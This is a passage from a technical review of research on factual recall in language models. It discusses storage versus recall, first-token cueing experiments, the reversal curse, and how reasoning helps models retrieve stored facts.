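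The two rules also exaggerate this contrast. If a model again passes each task independently, with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, the storage rates are 99.8% and 97.8%, while the recall rates are 81% and 52%. A difference of ten percentage points on each task becomes two points in storage and 29 in recall. This doesn't undermine the finding that strong models store most of the rare facts, unless the passages revealed those facts. But it makes the claim that rarity harms recall much more than storage less secure.

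Rare facts probably appear in fewer wordings during training, which led to lookup failures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But if a rare fact scores only slightly above a more common alternative, the model could also switch to the alternative during selection or at the output, and these tests can't distinguish between the two causes.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is consistent with the reversal curse. But when the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from Paterson to the band should fail with or without options. In their view, the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in reverse.

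But a model can answer the multiple-choice version using the forward link alone. The options for the Paterson question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The model can look up each band's bassist and pick the band whose bassist is Paterson. Without options, it has no band name to start from. A missing reverse link, which is a lookup failure, would therefore produce the reported pattern of recognition without recall. Selection and output failures are also possible, but the multiple-choice results aren't evidence against the view that the model stores each direction separately.

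### Supplying the start of the answer

WikiProfile helps the model by adding a passage to the question, while Sok and colleagues help it by supplying the first token of the answer, such as "Can". They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, but the method doesn't need access to hidden states, only the ability to write the beginning of the model's reply.

On three sets of English questions, counting only answers of at least two tokens, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors. The share was between 40% and 50% in 13 of the 16 models, and it didn't fall as model size increased. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, from 4.2% of them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 37.2% in the smallest model.

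The gain in accuracy depends on the token being right. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, Sok and colleagues also supplied the most probable token that did not begin the right answer, such as the start of "Sydney". This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. In the smaller of the two, a neutral opening such as "Given the question, my answer is:" barely changed accuracy.

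However, a correct token also carries information. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 60%, Melbourne 25%, Canberra 10% and Perth 5% (invented figures). The token "Can" rules out the other three cities, providing log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the answer. The model will now name Canberra even if its weights hold only a list of Australian cities and nothing about which is the capital, though it still has to use the question to avoid "Cancún". The correction shows that the model associates Canberra with Australia, but the token may have supplied the information needed to choose Canberra over the other cities.

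How often the cue worked depended on how highly the model had ranked the right first token beforehand. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token before the cue | Share of errors | Errors corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

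In the first row, the model had already begun with the right token, so the cue left the input unchanged. The few corrections there probably come from small differences between runs or in the grading.

An answer's rank isn't enough to classify the errors in the second row as output failures and those in the last row as lookup failures. An answer can come second because attention delivered only a little of it, which would be a selection failure, or rank very low because the last layers pushed it down. The cue can correct an error whatever the earlier fault was, as can Ruscio and Thompson's edit to the final state.

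### Matching a right start with a wrong one

Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue test to separate recognition from the information in the cue. For example, one question is about the host of the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another is about the host of the 1908 Olympics (London). The model answers each question twice, once from the first token of "Paris" and once from the first token of "London". Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that the model always completes confidently doesn't favor the right answers overall.

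They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place or a person, and chose pairs in which the model had assigned about equal probability to the right and wrong starts. They used only questions where the right start was not among the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Then they measured the average entropy of each continuation, which is low when the model is confident about every token.

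Either cue usually changed the model's answer. But the four models tested were more confident in the continuation from the right start on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. A cue that only narrowed the options should not create this preference, so the models do seem to recognize some right answers that they would not have produced without the cue.

It isn't clear what the models recognize. If the partner question is about Canada, the wrong start comes from "Ottawa", and a vague association between Canberra and Australia could be enough to favour "Can". Matching the probabilities of the first tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The strongest rival from the same country is usually missing, as it is from Ruscio and Thompson's decoys.

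For each question, Sok and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 continue from 36 starts, one for each letter and digit. A right answer was among the continuations for 64.2% of questions, but choosing the continuation with the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Ordinary beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, reached 53.0%. When the model's own first character was wrong, the continuation from the right character had higher confidence than the median of the others 82.7% of the time, but higher confidence than the continuation from the model's own wrong start only 39.9% of the time. An example of this pattern would be ranking "Canberra" above an arbitrary city but below "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The pattern fits both a selection or output failure, in which a strong wrong answer beats the right one, and a lookup failure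 that returned only vague associations with the country.

To test further whether the weights held the facts, Sok and colleagues sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each question, without a cue. In the same Llama model, at least one chain reached the right answer for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They say that Calderon and colleagues use this criterion for stored facts, but WikiProfile excludes reasoning from its storage tasks, because a model can reach an answer by inference or a lucky guess, and it requires a majority of right answers rather than one in 16. The result shows that cues and repeated sampling tend to correct the same errors, which is weaker evidence of storage.

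### Recall through reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, it has to produce its own cues. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied why this helps with simple factual questions, which don't need to be broken into steps. It tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Users can switch reasoning on or off in these models, so the study could compare the two modes without changing the weights.

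Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a pass@100 of about 63%. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, for values of k up to 100. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Reasoning didn't help more on questions labeled in the dataset as needing several steps or reasoning than on the others, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

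Pass@k can't distinguish recall from varied guessing. If reasoning only led the model to name more cities over 100 attempts, "Canberra" would still turn up more often. WikiProfile is stricter because most of the eight answers have to be right. Calderon and colleagues found that in the models trained to reason, reasoning also made right answers more consistent, which more varied guessing wouldn't do. In three Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because they were prompted to, reasoning raised the chance of at least one right answer but made consistently right answers rarer.

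In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that failed the storage tests. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. They acknowledge that inference from related facts could explain part of the difference, since a model that lacks a fact often lacks related ones too. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. In GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

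A model could close that gap without a reverse link. When asked which band Paterson helped to form, it can list several Scottish bands and recall the bassist of each, as it can with multiple-choice options. Gekhman and colleagues found that the reasoning in their study often listed candidate answers.

### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested them on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is extra computation, which would help regardless of the reasoning's content. To isolate it, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

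To test whether the model simply performs better in its reasoning mode, regardless of length, they also tried the sentence just once in that mode. The longer version consistently did better. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens of repetition and then declined. No length matched real reasoning over the whole range of k.

On a single attempt, repeating a meaningless sentence came close to matching the accuracy of ordinary reasoning. Elsewhere in the study, ordinary reasoning averages 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures cover the same questions, meaningless text accounts for most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy from reasoning.

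The study describes the extra tokens as a way around the limited depth of one forward pass. In a standard transformer, fixed text can't add depth in that sense, because every position goes through the same number of layers and attention can only read what earlier positions held one layer down. A result from the top layer returns to the bottom only when the model generates text, as the next token. The repeated sentence gives the model more positions to process in parallel, like the rows of dots that helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. These positions might find a value that the first lookup missed, collect more information about the relation, or change the final state enough to alter a close ranking. The original errors could therefore have been failures of lookup, selection or output.

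The second mechanism is priming, in which the model recalls related facts that make the answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning and remove any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer. They gave the remaining facts to the model being tested, either in place of its reasoning or in the prompt with reasoning off. In both settings, the facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts in place of the reasoning did as well as the full reasoning.

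In one test, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered Jitari Malla without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the tenth king from the list and gave the model only the remaining facts, with reasoning switched off, and it still answered Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

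This is good evidence that the content matters. It fits a lookup failure especially well, because the first nine kings make a much better key for the tenth than the question alone does. But the facts could also help the model select the right attribute, or raise the answer's final score. In some cases the model might also have copied the answer from the prompt, because the filter removed statements that presented a name as the answer to the question but could leave the name on the list in another role. Deleting every mention would have ruled this out, but the researchers considered that too aggressive.

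Models may not use either mechanism as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. They conclude that the models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check can teach them to do better. They note that the most useful text is whatever helps the model recall the fact, even if it isn't a logical argument.

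The related facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions might cause both kinds of error, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate with correct ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. But some of these rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis pushes the fitted slope below 1 even if false facts do no harm. The comparison also doesn't change any facts, so it can't show whether false facts caused the wrong answers or appeared because the lookup was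 already going badly.

Keeping only the traces whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts used web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training instead, so that the model wouldn't need search when it answers.
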